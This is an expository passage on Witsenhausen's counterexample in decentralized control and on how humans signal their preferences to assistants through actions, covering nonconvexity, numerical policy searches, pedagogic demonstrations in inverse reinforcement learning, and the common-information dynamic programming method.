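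Witsenhausen had anticipated part of this objection, noting that links between distant stations are noisy, delayed and cost money to run. Grover and Sahai argue that the difficulty remains with any imperfect link. For any fixed, finite capacity, there are problems in which signaling policies outperform linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor. Linear policies waste the link by using it to send a coarse description of the state that the second controller can already work out from its own observation.

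In *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control* (Grover and Sahai, 2010), the two controllers use both channels together. The strategy relies on binning, in which many possible states share a label that separates only those the second controller might confuse. In the taxi example, the human could leave on the hour or at half past and send a single message saying which, and the assistant would work out the hour from the packing. The human's adjustments would now cost about 0.03 and the assistant's mistakes would still cost about 0.10, so one bit of speech would reduce the total from 0.22 to 0.13. A vague message such as "fairly late today" would reduce it much less, because the assistant can already see that.

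Real conversation carries more than one bit, and a human who can state the departure time exactly has no reason to round it. The counterexample is more relevant when speaking is slow or inconvenient, or when the human finds it hard to say what they want.

### More than one exchange

In the counterexample, the human acts once and the assistant responds once. Adding steps does not by itself make linear policies perform well. Zhu and Başar studied longer chains in which each controller sees only a noisy version of the state its predecessor left, and the two penalties become a sum over the whole chain. For a chain of any fixed length, if the sum penalizes only the final error and the changes made before the last step, the best linear policy loses its advantage over doing nothing until the last step as the variance of the starting state grows.

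Repeated exchanges can make a different problem easier. *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel* (Chen and Gündüz, 2026) considers a leader and a follower who steer a system toward a target that only the leader knows. They cannot send each other messages, but both see the system's state at every step. The leader adds a small signal about the target to its control input. The follower subtracts the effects it can already account for and uses what remains to improve its estimate of the target.

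A stronger signal disturbs the system more but lets the follower learn sooner. Chen and Gündüz proved that the follower's error shrinks to zero over time if the leader keeps signaling in every direction in which it can act. In their simulations, the total cost comes close to what the pair could achieve if the leader told the follower the target at the start.

This is closer to the original assistance game, because the assistant there can learn θ gradually. Chen and Gündüz say their problem is relatively easy because the message is known in advance to be the target. In the counterexample, the second controller needs to know X₁, which the first controller is still free to choose. Their scheme also requires the follower to know how the leader encodes the target, or it could not separate the signal from the random disturbances.

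## Nonconvexity and the search for the optimal policy

The best pair of policies for Witsenhausen's problem is still unknown at the benchmark values, k = 0.2 and σ = 5. The main obstacle is that the problem is nonconvex, so the simplest ways of searching for a good pair fail.

### Blending two good pairs

Averaging the actions that two policies prescribe for each observation gives a blend of the two. A team problem is convex if the loss from a blend of two pairs of policies is never greater than the average of the two pairs' losses. In a nonconvex problem, some blends have a greater loss than this average, and a blend can be worse than both of the original pairs.

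The communication problem, in which the human signals x through noise, has two equally good codes, sending x and sending −x. Each has an expected cost of 0.75 when the assistant uses the matching reply. Averaging the two policies gives one in which the human always sends 0 and the assistant always replies 0, with an expected cost of 1.

A search that keeps moving to better nearby pairs of policies can settle on a poor pair if the problem is nonconvex, but not if it is convex. Comparing the poor pair with those near it does not show that a better one exists elsewhere.

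### Improving one policy at a time

The most natural search alternates between the two controllers:

1. Hold the first controller's rule fixed. The second controller's best rule is then the average value of X₁ given Y, as Witsenhausen showed.
2. Hold that rule fixed. For each starting state x, the first controller picks the new state u that minimizes k²(u − x)² + R(u), where R(u) is the average squared error the second controller makes when the state is u.
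3. Repeat until neither step lowers the cost.

The cost never rises and cannot go below zero, so it converges. If neither step can lower the cost further, the pair of rules is by definition a person-by-person optimum. The procedure never compares this pair with pairs in which both rules are different.

Suppose the first controller starts by multiplying the state by a. Every later rule is then linear too, and each round replaces a with

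k² / (k² + 1/(1 + σ²a²)²).

The table follows two starting points at the benchmark values.

| Round | Start at a = 0.25 | Start at a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.208 | 0.678 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.862 |
| 3 | 0.087 | 0.939 |
| 4 | 0.054 | 0.955 |
| Limit | 0.042 | 0.958 |

Any positive start below 0.303 leads to 0.042 and any start above it leads to 0.958. The cost is 0.96 at both limits.

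The search reaches a much better policy if it starts with the first controller moving the state to +5 or −5 and the second guessing +5 or −5. The first controller's best response to those guesses is to move a positive x to about 4.81 + 0.038x instead of 5, accepting a small error in order to move the state less. This lowers the cost from 0.404 to about 0.389 and makes the rule's two flat steps slope slightly.

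A human and an assistant who take turns adapting to each other follow this procedure. In the taxi example, if the human starts by leaving at the ideal time and the assistant learns from that behavior, they will end up at 0.96. They could reach about 0.22 if the human left on the hour and the assistant expected it.

Near a = 0.958, a very small change would be enough to escape if both controllers changed their rules. Suppose the first controller adds a ripple to its rule, shifting the state by up to 0.2 in a wave that repeats about every 4.4 units. While the second controller keeps its old rule, the cost rises by about 0.0008. Once the second controller adapts, the cost falls by about 0.011, because the ripple bunches the states together and makes them easier to estimate. Alternating improvement misses this because it rejects the first step, which raises the cost. In the taxi example, the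 human would have to shift departures by up to two minutes for no immediate benefit, and the assistant would have to notice the pattern.

Zhu's *From Optimal Transport to Optimal Quantization* (September 2026) uses variational methods to examine whether linear policies are stable under small changes. As Lu and Li point out, a linear policy that passes Zhu's stability test need not be the best overall. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) uses a person-by-person approach to derive integral equations for the two controllers' policies, and proves a fixed-point theorem on the existence and uniqueness of solutions. A person-by-person solution still has to be compared with other candidates, since both linear minima are person-by-person optima at the benchmark values.

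### Transport cost and estimation error

Wu and Verdú (2011), in *Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, located the source of the nonconvexity by rewriting the problem. They replaced the search for two policies with a search for one probability distribution. If P is the distribution of the starting state X₀ and Q is the distribution of the intermediate state X₁, the lowest cost for a given Q is

k² W²(P, Q) + mmse(Q).

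The term W²(P, Q) comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods from suppliers to customers at the least cost. Here it is the smallest average squared distance by which the first controller can move the state to turn P into Q. On a line, an order-preserving rule, like those in Witsenhausen's existence proof, achieves this minimum. The term mmse(Q), the minimum mean-square error, is the average squared error of the best estimate of X₁ from Y.

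In this version, blending two distributions means tossing a coin to decide which one the state comes from. The transport cost is convex under such blends, because the first controller can use its plan for each distribution half the time. The resulting cost is the average of the two, and another plan may have a lower cost.

The estimation error is concave, so the error of a blend is at least the average of the errors of its parts. This is because the second controller doesn't see the coin, and it can't do better without that information than with it. For example, if X₁ is always +1 or always −1, the second controller knows the state and makes no error. If X₁ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average squared error is about 0.45.

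Wu and Verdú attribute the difficulty of the whole problem to this concavity. If the second term were minus the entropy of Q, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, the problem would be convex and the best Q would be Gaussian, which corresponds to a linear policy. The second term is instead the estimation error. Among all distributions with a given variance, a Gaussian Q has the lowest transport cost from a Gaussian start but is the hardest to estimate. The two-point policy has a larger transport cost but produces a state that is easy to estimate.

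McEneaney, Han and Liu (2011), in *An Optimization Approach to the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, searched over distributions in a similar way. They found that the control cost has a single minimum, where the first controller doesn't change the state. They also sketched a proof that the estimation error has a single minimum, where the state is always at the same point. The sum of the two can have several minima. Their experiments suggested that the sum often has only one, but they did not establish for which values of k and σ this holds.

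Searching over Q removes one trap, because the second controller's rule adjusts whenever Q changes. In this version, the ripple near a = 0.958 lowers the cost immediately. But a search that starts exactly at the linear policy still needs a small perturbation to move away from it. Wu and Verdú note that some linear policy always satisfies the first-order condition for an optimum, so the slope of the cost there is zero in every direction.

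### Fifty years of numerical searches

Most searches for a good policy look for a staircase, in which the first controller moves the state to one of several levels. Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2014) compiled the main results at the benchmark values and added their own in *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*. Earlier searches include an ordinal optimization method by Deng and Ho, neural networks by Baglietto, Parisini and Zoppoli, a hierarchical search by Lee, Lau and Ho, and a learning method by Li, Marden and Shamma.

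| Year | Search | Levels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Witsenhausen | 2 | 0.404253 |
| 1999 | Deng and Ho | 4 | 0.190 |
| 2001 | Baglietto, Parisini and Zoppoli | 5, sloped | 0.1701 |
| 2001 | Lee, Lau and Ho | 7, sloped | 0.1673132 |
| 2009 | Li, Marden and Shamma | 7, sloped | 0.1670790 |
| 2011 | Karlsson and colleagues | 8, sloped | 0.16692462 |
| 2014 | Mehmetoglu and colleagues | 10, sloped | 0.16692291 |

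Most of the gain came from the first few extra levels. The cost fell by only about 0.2% between Lee, Lau and Ho's result and the 2014 result. Going from eight levels to ten in the annealing search changed the cost in the seventh decimal place.

Deterministic annealing is named after the slow cooling of metals. Mehmetoglu and colleagues describe the first controller's rule as a set of straight pieces, each covering part of the line. At first, a starting state x belongs to each piece m with a probability proportional to exp(−Dₘ(x)/T), where Dₘ(x) is the cost of using that piece at x and T is the temperature.

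The algorithm minimizes D − TH, where D is the expected cost, T is the temperature, and H is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the assignment of states to pieces is. When T is high, every state belongs equally to every piece, and the pieces are all alike. As T falls, the algorithm keeps a slightly altered copy of each piece. At certain temperatures, the copies move apart instead of merging back together, and the staircase gains a step. When T reaches zero, every state belongs to the piece that gives it the lowest cost. In one run, the cost fell from 0.351 at T = 5 to 0.190 at T = 0.275 and 0.167 at T = 0.005.

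Slow cooling helps because it delays the choice of how many steps to use and where to put them, whereas a greedy method makes that choice early and then improves it only locally. Annealing lowers the risk of ending at a poor local minimum but does not guarantee the best policy.

The result also depends on how a search represents policies. In 2026 Lu and Li ran a search at the same values to check their theory, using 81 output levels on ranges of equal probability and several starting points. It reached 0.17356729, about 4% above the 2014 figure, despite using many more levels.

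Wu and Verdú proved that none of these staircases can be exactly optimal. They used the first-order condition to show that if a first policy f is optimal, there is a function H such that H(f(x)) = x for every x. This rules out flat steps, because H could not recover x from f(x) on a flat stretch. H is also analytic, so its values on any short interval determine it everywhere. If f had a sloped step, H would be straight on an interval and therefore straight everywhere, which would make f one straight line with no jumps. An optimal policy is therefore either linear throughout or not linear on any interval.

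### How much better could the best policy be?

The costs in the table are upper limits on the lowest possible cost. Shrinking improvements suggest that the optimum is close but don't prove it, since all the searches could be missing a different kind of policy. To measure the remaining gap, researchers need a lower limit that applies to every pair of policies.

Grover and colleagues proved a lower bound that is useful for every k and σ. To derive it, they built on a version of the problem in which the state is a long list of numbers instead of a single number. In the limit of infinitely long lists, policies based on rounding have a cost within a constant factor of the optimum, and that factor is the same for all k and σ.

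Long lists are easier to analyze because their average squared noise is predictable. Over a million numbers, it is almost exactly 1. With a single number, the noise is occasionally much larger than usual. Grover and colleagues adapted sphere packing, a technique from coding theory, to account for these rare events. Even when a policy leaves wide gaps between levels, noise will sometimes cause one level to be mistaken for another, so the policy's average error can't fall below a certain amount. This stronger lower limit let them extend the constant-factor guarantee to lists of any fixed length, including a single number.

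A constant-factor guarantee is weak for a designer who wants to get within a few percent of the optimum, but it lets the designer use a rounding rule instead of searching through all possible functions. In the taxi example, leaving on the hour is such a rule. People can follow it without a computer, and its cost of 0.22 is about a third above the best figure in the table.

A designer can also get as close to the exact optimum as they wish. Wu and Verdú showed that staircases with enough levels come arbitrarily close to the lowest cost. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies in Decentralized Stochastic Control* (2015) proves a related result for a class of team problems and shows that Witsenhausen's problem belongs to it. The method restricts observations to a bounded range and rounds them to a finite grid. As the range widens and the grid becomes finer,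 the best policies for the simplified problem approach the optimal cost of the original. The method doesn't provide a fast way to solve the simplified problem, and the discrete version of Witsenhausen's problem is NP-complete.

### When linear policies are optimal

Lu and Li's theorem, from October 2026, settles exactly when the first controller should give up on signaling with steps. Linear policies are optimal if k is at least a threshold k_c(σ), and only then. If σ is at most ½, the threshold is zero, so linear policies are optimal for every k. If σ is above ½, the threshold is

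k_c(σ) = (2 − q)√(1 − q²),

where q is the only number between 0 and 1 that satisfies

σ² q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1.

At σ = 5, q is about 0.0194 and the threshold is about 1.98, roughly ten times the benchmark value of k, 0.2. The threshold rises toward 2 as σ grows. Wu and Verdú had shown that, for large σ, nonlinear policies do better when k is below 0.564, so the theorem greatly enlarges the range of k for which this is known.

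In the taxi example, k² is how bad the human's inconvenience is relative to a booking error of the same size. Linear policies become optimal only when k² reaches a threshold of about 3.9, where leaving ten minutes away from the ideal time is almost four times as bad as a taxi that is ten minutes off. At k = 2, the best first policy multiplies the state by about 0.9996, so the human leaves at almost exactly the ideal time.

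Below the threshold, a nonlinear policy may not be noticeably better. Lu and Li searched numerically for improvements on the best linear policy at 192 combinations of k and σ. They found none at the 86 points above the threshold, as the theorem predicts, and found improvements at only 39 of the 106 points below it. They suggest that such a search can miss gains that come only from rare, extreme starting states.

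Those extreme states are central to the proof. The linear policy with a ≈ 0.042 shrinks every state almost to zero, which has a very high cost when the state starts far from zero. Suppose the first controller instead sets the state to 17 whenever it starts above 15 and to −17 whenever it starts below −15, and the second controller guesses 17 or −17 when its observation is close to that value. This affects only about one starting state in 370, but it lowers the total cost from 0.960 to about 0.932. Neither controller would lower the cost by making its half of the change alone.

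Lu and Li apply the same idea ever further out. Suppose an optimal first policy f behaves like a straight line for large x, so that f(x)/x approaches a fixed number α. The first-order condition then requires

k²(1 − α) = α/(1 + α²σ²)².

At the benchmark values, this equation has the three solutions found earlier, 0.042, 0.303 and 0.958. But if α is too small, the controllers can lower the cost by reserving a special point for sufficiently extreme states. At σ = 5, this rules out any α below about 0.9996, so all three candidates fail.

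The other half of the proof shows that a linear policy that passes both tests is the best of all policies, by comparing the cost of moving away from the corresponding Gaussian distribution with the largest possible improvement in the estimate. The two conditions are the same, so the boundary is exact. On and above the boundary, the optimal pair is also unique, apart from changes on a set of states with probability zero.

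### Policies that no ordinary formula describes

Lu and Li prove that below the boundary no optimal first policy is *tame*, which is a stronger result than nonlinearity. The term comes from a branch of logic and geometry that studies well-behaved sets and functions. Its definition uses collections of basic operations that include addition, multiplication and comparison of real numbers. A collection qualifies if every set of real numbers it can define consists of finitely many points and intervals, and a function is tame if some qualifying collection can define its graph.

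Polynomials, roots, exponentials and logarithms are tame, and so are functions built from finitely many such pieces. The sine function on the whole line is not tame, because it crosses zero at infinitely many separate points. A tame function must eventually rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant, so if it stays within bounds, it approaches a limit.

The proof uses this property. Lu and Li show that f(x)/x stays within bounds for an optimal first policy. If f were tame, this ratio would approach a limit as x grows, but below the boundary it must keep moving between a lower and a higher value. Even a staircase with infinitely many evenly spaced steps cannot be optimal there, because its ratio approaches 1. The optimal policy must depart from every straight line by amounts that grow in proportion to x.

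This means that no finite formula built from the tame functions above can be an exact solution. The exact optimum also can't belong to any tame family with a fixed number of adjustable parameters. Neural networks of a fixed size with the usual building blocks are such a family, so no amount of training would make one exactly optimal.

The theorem does not rule out good approximations, and Lu and Li state that it does not imply a performance gap between tame policies and the optimum. It also does not rule out describing the optimal policy by an infinite series or by a function that is not tame. The theorem concerns the policy's behavior far out in the tails. At σ = 5, fewer than one starting state in a million is more than 25 units from zero, so the policy's behavior beyond that point has almost no effect on the average cost.

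For a human and an assistant, the difficulty of finding a good starting point matters more than the lack of an exact formula for the best policy. If they start from a linear policy and take turns adapting, they can lose most of the available benefit, while using a ten-level policy instead of the optimal one loses very little.

### Several minima with only two numbers to choose

The search for the best joint policy can be nonconvex even when it covers only two numbers. Zhu and Başar found this in a chain of three controllers, the first two of which can use only linear rules. The first controller removes a fraction a of the state. The second sees the result through noise and subtracts a fraction b of what it sees. The third also sees through noise and makes the final estimate.

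A numerical search found three local minima when k was 0.2 for both moves, the starting standard deviation was 5, and the noise at each link had variance 1.

| Approach | What the first two controllers do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | The first removes about 95% of the state and the second does almost nothing | 0.958 |
| Defer | Both do very little and leave the work to the final estimate | 0.958 |
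| Relay | The first removes about half the state and the second subtracts 75% of what it sees | 0.901 |

The best approach depends on the variance of the starting state. Canceling is best below a variance of about 21.9, relaying from there to about 28.2, and deferring above that. The three minima stay far apart throughout, so the best values of a and b jump at each threshold instead of changing gradually. Relaying also stops being the best approach if the first link's noise variance rises from 1 to 2.

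These jumps create a problem for controllers who compute their policies separately. Suppose one estimates the starting variance at 28 and another at 28.5. Both may solve the problem correctly, but because of this small difference, one will prepare to relay and the other to defer.

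## Why the human's best actions also send signals

A human with an assistant, like the first controller in Witsenhausen's problem, can often do better by choosing an action that is slightly worse on its own but easier for the assistant to interpret.

### Signals, cheap talk and deception

Signaling means choosing an action partly for the information it gives the other party. It differs from cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that affect the reward only through the response they bring. In the A-or-B game, action 2 is a signal with a penalty of 0.2. Without the penalty, the human's choice between the two actions would be cheap talk. Cheap talk lacks the tension between an action's usefulness and its informativeness, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues see as the core of the assistance problem.

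A deceiver also tries to influence someone's beliefs, but to get a response that the other person would regret, which requires a conflict of interest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast assistance games with the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer sets incentives for an employee who has their own aims. The assistant in an assistance game has no aims of its own, so it can go wrong only by not knowing what the human wants. A human who misled it into a worse response would lose as much as it did.

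Some signals work even if the receiver doesn't recognize them as signals. *Virtual bargaining*, a theory of social decision-making, gives the example of a gazelle that leaps in front of lions. Only a fast gazelle can do this, so the leaps reveal its fitness even if the lions don't understand why it is leaping. But a goalkeeper who points at a defender conveys nothing about the next pass unless the defender takes the gesture as communication. A human's actions can inform an assistant in either way.

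### A reason to teach

If the shared reward is the sum of what the human's action earns and what the assistant's response earns, the human should accept a worse action whenever it improves the response by more than the reward lost. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this gives the human a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, even though neither is an explicit objective. The human still gains nothing by conveying details that would not change what the assistant does.

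In the main example, a human and an assistant make paperclips and staples. The human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The assistant watches, and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

Suppose the assistant assumes that the human simply makes whatever they value most. If the human makes two staples, the assistant concludes that θ is below ½, with an average of ¼. At that average, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each item are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. If the human makes one of each, the assistant concludes that θ is exactly ½, the only value at which such a human might choose that. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50, because 90 of one kind would be worth only 45.

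Now suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples.

| Human makes | Value of the human's items | Assistant makes | Value of its output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | **51.00** |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 45.08 |

By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 but raises the value of the assistant's output by 4.1. The assistant wrongly concludes that θ is exactly ½, but this is not deception, because the assistant responds as it would have if it had known θ.

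The human should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. Making one of each always leads to a total of 1 + 50 = 51. Making two staples leads to 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ), which is less than 51 when θ is above 41/92. Making two paperclips leads to 92θ, which is less than 51 when θ is below 51/92.

Once the human behaves this way, the assistant can correct its belief and take one of each as a sign that θ lies in that range. The average θ is still ½, so the assistant's best response doesn't change, and the pair has reached an equilibrium after a single change by the human. This equilibrium is also the joint optimum, with an expected reward of 69.27, compared with 69 if the human ignores the assistant. If the assistant knew θ from the start, they would earn 69.28.

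In the A-or-B game, expert behavior reveals nothing about what the human wants, so starting from it doesn't help. It does help in the office-supply game, because an assistant that assumes the human is an expert already responds usefully when the human makes one paperclip and one staple, and the human only has to take advantage of that response. The task also favors the convention in which making paperclips asks for paperclips. If the pair reversed the code, so that the human made staples to ask for paperclips, neither could do better by changing alone. But the human would be making items they don't want, and the expected reward would fall to 68.28.

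### The theorem on expert demonstrations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove a theorem about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone values from their behavior. The method usually assumes that the person is an expert who acts as if nobody were learning from them. The theorem concerns apprenticeship games, in which the assistant watches the human act and then works alone. In some of these games, if the assistant responds optimally to expert behavior, the human can do better by departing from that behavior.

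One example is enough to prove the theorem, and in some tasks the assistant can still learn all it needs from the human's most efficient action. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behavior to teach the assistant faster. An assistant that assumes expert behavior would then be wrong about the users who understand it best.

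Such an assistant can also reach a point where nothing the human does will correct it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this in their block-building task. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human and the assistant will each add one. A low shape needs both new blocks at the side, and a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. A human expert who wants the low shape always builds at the side, while one who wants the tall shape has no preference between starting at the side and starting on top.

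Suppose the assistant gives the low shape a probability b, and the human then places a block at the side. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b).

If b is ¼, the new probability is only 0.4, so the assistant puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. Starting on top instead would have made the low shape impossible. Whenever b is below ⅓, a human who wants the low shape can't get it, however rational the assistant believes them to be.

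An assistant does better if it expects the human to think about what it will infer. It reasons that a human who wanted the tall shape would have built on top, which would have been clearer and just as good for the task, so a block at the side must mean the low shape. Sending this signal doesn't set back the human's work, but the assistant has to interpret the block's placement as a deliberate choice.

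### Teaching a robot to navigate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game. The robot then started from a random square and moved on its own. Each square's reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, which measured how close the square was to known points. Only the human knew the weights.

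An expert demonstration earned as much reward as possible along the way. An instructive demonstration was a path τ that maximized

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here θ is the list of weights and φ(τ) gives the total of each feature along the path, so the first term is the reward earned. The list φ_θ contains the totals the robot would expect from someone with those weights. The second term penalizes paths whose totals differ from these, and η sets how much reward the human will give up to match them.

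In one example, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that area was. The instructive path visited both areas with high rewards, which taught the robot more about the whole grid. The robot needed this knowledge because it could start anywhere.

The experiment used 500 random sets of weights in each condition. With both 3 and 10 features, instructive demonstrations brought the robot's estimate closer to the true weights, and the robot lost less reward when it acted on that estimate. These results show that teaching helps when the human knows how the robot learns, but they don't show that people would choose instructive paths.

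A follow-up experiment varied how close to optimal the robot assumed the human's behavior was. The robot lost the least reward when it assumed an intermediate level. If it assumes that the human moves at random, it can't learn anything from the path. If it assumes perfect behavior, it can expect the same path from people with very different preferences. For example, someone who values two places at 10 and 9 and someone who values them at 10 and 1 might both go straight to the first. A robot that expects some imperfection can treat a visit to the second place as evidence that the human values it too.

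### Signaling by waiting

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) models a human who chooses actions with the robot's beliefs in mind and a robot that interprets them accordingly. The human is more likely to choose better actions but can make mistakes. In the paper's cooking task, the human can't or won't say which recipe they want.

In one case, the human wants soup but the robot initially expects salad. On the second turn, the human waits. How the robot interprets this depends on how it expects the human to behave. If it expects the human to act as if the robot already knew the recipe, it fails to work out that the human wants soup. If it expects the human to teach it, it reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup.

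Fisac and colleagues then calculated how often the pair would make the right dish when there were four possible recipes. With a human who made few errors, the pair succeeded 97% of the time if the human taught and the robot expected it, but only 46% of the time under standard inverse reinforcement learning. Teaching helped little when the human's choices were mostly noise, raising the success rate from 24% to 29%.

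Waiting can be the best signal even when there is useful work to do. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a similar game, where the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. Both recipes need meat and bread, but only the soup needs tomatoes. In the best joint policy, the robot starts with the meat while the human prepares tomatoes if they want soup and does nothing if they want a sandwich. A human working alone would have no reason to wait, but here preparing bread could leave the robot unsure which dish they want. In the paper's tests with different numbers of recipes, the best joint policy always produced the right dish, while standard inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time.

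### Do people teach this way?

People often change how they do something when they want someone to learn it. A parent showing a child how to tie a shoe moves slowly and exaggerates each step. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, explain such demonstrations as a combination of planning to change the world and planning to change the observer's beliefs. The parent wants to tie the shoe and to teach the child how.

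In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) report two experiments, first presented in 2016, that compared people doing a task with people showing it to someone else. In the first, participants moved to one of three goals on a grid. Some were paid for reaching the goal, and others for how well a partner did after watching them. For two of the goals, some routes made the destination clearer early on. Participants who were showing the task took those routes 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for those who were only doing it. The showing group favored these routes even though their arrival would reveal the goal anyway.

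In the second experiment, participants crossed a grid of colored tiles, and some colors lost them points. Those who were showing visited a wider variety of safe colors and returned to earlier tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 in the other group. A standard learning algorithm, which wasn't designed to expect teaching, inferred the rewards more accurately from their paths than from the other group's. But the two groups earned about the same number of points, so the experiment doesn't measure how much people would sacrifice to teach.

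Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, found that observers tend to see movements as communicative when they are repetitive and unlikely to serve any outside purpose. Going back and forth over safe tiles fits that description.

Some people who are asked to teach don't do so as the models predict. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, reanalyzed the colored-tile data and compared each participant's behavior with a model of teaching and a model of just doing the task. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the participants who had been asked to teach. An assistant that always expects teaching will therefore sometimes read a message into ordinary behavior.

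Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, one designed to expect people to teach it and one that used standard inverse reinforcement learning. The robots performed about equally well with two, three or four possible recipes, but the one that expected teaching did significantly better with five. Ten participants preferred it. Many said they had behaved similarly with both robots, which suggests that teaching came naturally to them. However, most had technical backgrounds, and the experimenters had told them which robot expected to be taught.

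### Why not just say it?

As in the taxi example, a human who can easily say exactly what they want doesn't need to signal through action. But speaking takes effort. In the office-supply game, a human who has learned to signal would gain at most about 0.11 by speaking, because the signal already gets the right response in nearly every case. If the effort of speaking outweighs that gain, the human does better to make one of each without speaking.

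Language works better than demonstration when the human can put the relevant distinction into words. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired people in a game where one player knew which colored shapes earned points and had to teach the other. Some teachers sent chat messages, and others demonstrated by moving through the game. Messages worked better overall, and their advantage grew as the rules became more complex.

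In a second experiment, some teachers could see which objects were valuable but not their shape, color or fill. They couldn't describe the rule, so they wrote messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative". Messages became much less effective, while demonstrations worked about as well as before. Similarly, someone may know which designs they like but be unable to explain why, and an assistant may learn more from watching them choose than from asking. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) had also found, in *Show or Tell?*, that demonstration holds up better than explanation when the teacher and learner perceive different things.

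An action can also be informative without being a deliberate signal. In the 2023 experiment, three-quarters of the demonstrations earned the highest possible score, so teachers usually taught by doing the task well. An assistant can learn from such behavior, but it shouldn't assume that every detail is meant to communicate something.

Even words need interpretation. Ho, Cushman and colleagues give the example of a friend who says they ate some of the pizza in the refrigerator. The sentence would still be true if the friend had eaten all of it, but the listener infers that some is left, because a friend who had eaten it all would have said so. An assistant has to interpret a request in the same way, by considering what else the human could have said.

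Actions can also fill in what a vague request leaves out. Suppose the human in the office-supply game says they slightly prefer staples, which could mean θ is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.5. The assistant should make 90 staples if θ is 0.41 but 50 of each if it is 0.49. The human can show the assistant which case applies by making two staples in the first and one of each in the second.

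## The common-information method

The office-supply and cooking games are small enough to solve by comparing policies directly. Longer games need dynamic programming, but its usual form fails for a team because a planner cannot calculate the value of a situation such as "the human has just played action 2" without knowing the human's policy. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, solved this problem by basing the planning on what both parties know.

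### Splitting what the parties know

Common information is what both parties know and know that they share, and private information is what only one of them knows. Suppose the human and the assistant can both see whether it is raining, only the human knows whether a visitor is coming, and only the assistant knows whether the car is free. Each then chooses between two actions. Each party's policy must specify an action for four cases, one for each combination of the weather and that party's private fact. Each party therefore has 2⁴ = 16 possible policies, and there are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of policies.

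Nayyar and colleagues start from a problem of this size and show that a planner can treat each value of the common information separately. On a rainy day, each party needs only a rule for using its private fact. Each party has four possible rules, so the planner compares 16 pairs. Dry days take another 16 comparisons, for a total of 32 instead of 256. The planner still finds the best joint policy, because what the parties would do on a dry day doesn't affect the reward on a rainy one. If the shared observation had ten possible values instead of two, the planner would make 160 comparisons instead of about a trillion.

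### The coordinator

For problems with many steps, the method uses an imaginary coordinator who sees all the common information and none of the private information. Each step goes as follows:

1. The coordinator gives each party a prescription, which is a rule that maps the party's private information to an action.
2. Each party applies its prescription to what it privately knows, and acts.
3. Some of what the parties have seen and done becomes common information.
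4. The coordinator updates its belief, which gives the probability of every combination of world state and private information.

The coordinator has to choose rules because any action it chose directly could depend only on the common information. In an assistance game, the human's knowledge of what they want would then go unused.

The coordinator is the only decision-maker, and it has a perfect memory. Its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which one decision-maker acts over time without seeing the full state. The hidden state is the state of the world together with the parties' private information, and each of the coordinator's actions is a pair of prescriptions.

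The coordinator's belief is a sufficient statistic, so the coordinator can forget the rest of the common history without losing any reward. The belief and the prescriptions determine the expected reward for the current step. Together with the newly shared information, they also determine the next belief, by Bayes' rule. Neither calculation depends on how the coordinator chose those prescriptions. This property was missing before, and it holds here because the coordinator knows which prescription the human is following and therefore what action 2 means.

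Let π be the current belief, δ the pair of prescriptions, r the reward for the step and π′ the next belief. If the last step is T, the dynamic program is

V_T(π) = max over δ of E[ r | π, δ ],

V_t(π) = max over δ of E[ r + V_{t+1}(π′) | π, δ ] for earlier steps.

The planner solves the last step for every belief and works backward.

The solution also applies to the original team, which has no coordinator. A pair of policies determines what each party does for every combination of private and common information, so fixing the common information leaves a pair of prescriptions. Every pair of policies therefore corresponds to a coordinator strategy, and vice versa. Given the same chance events, the two produce the same actions and states throughout, so their expected rewards are equal. Mahajan and Mannan point out that each party can do the coordinator's calculations itself, because the calculations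 use only common information.

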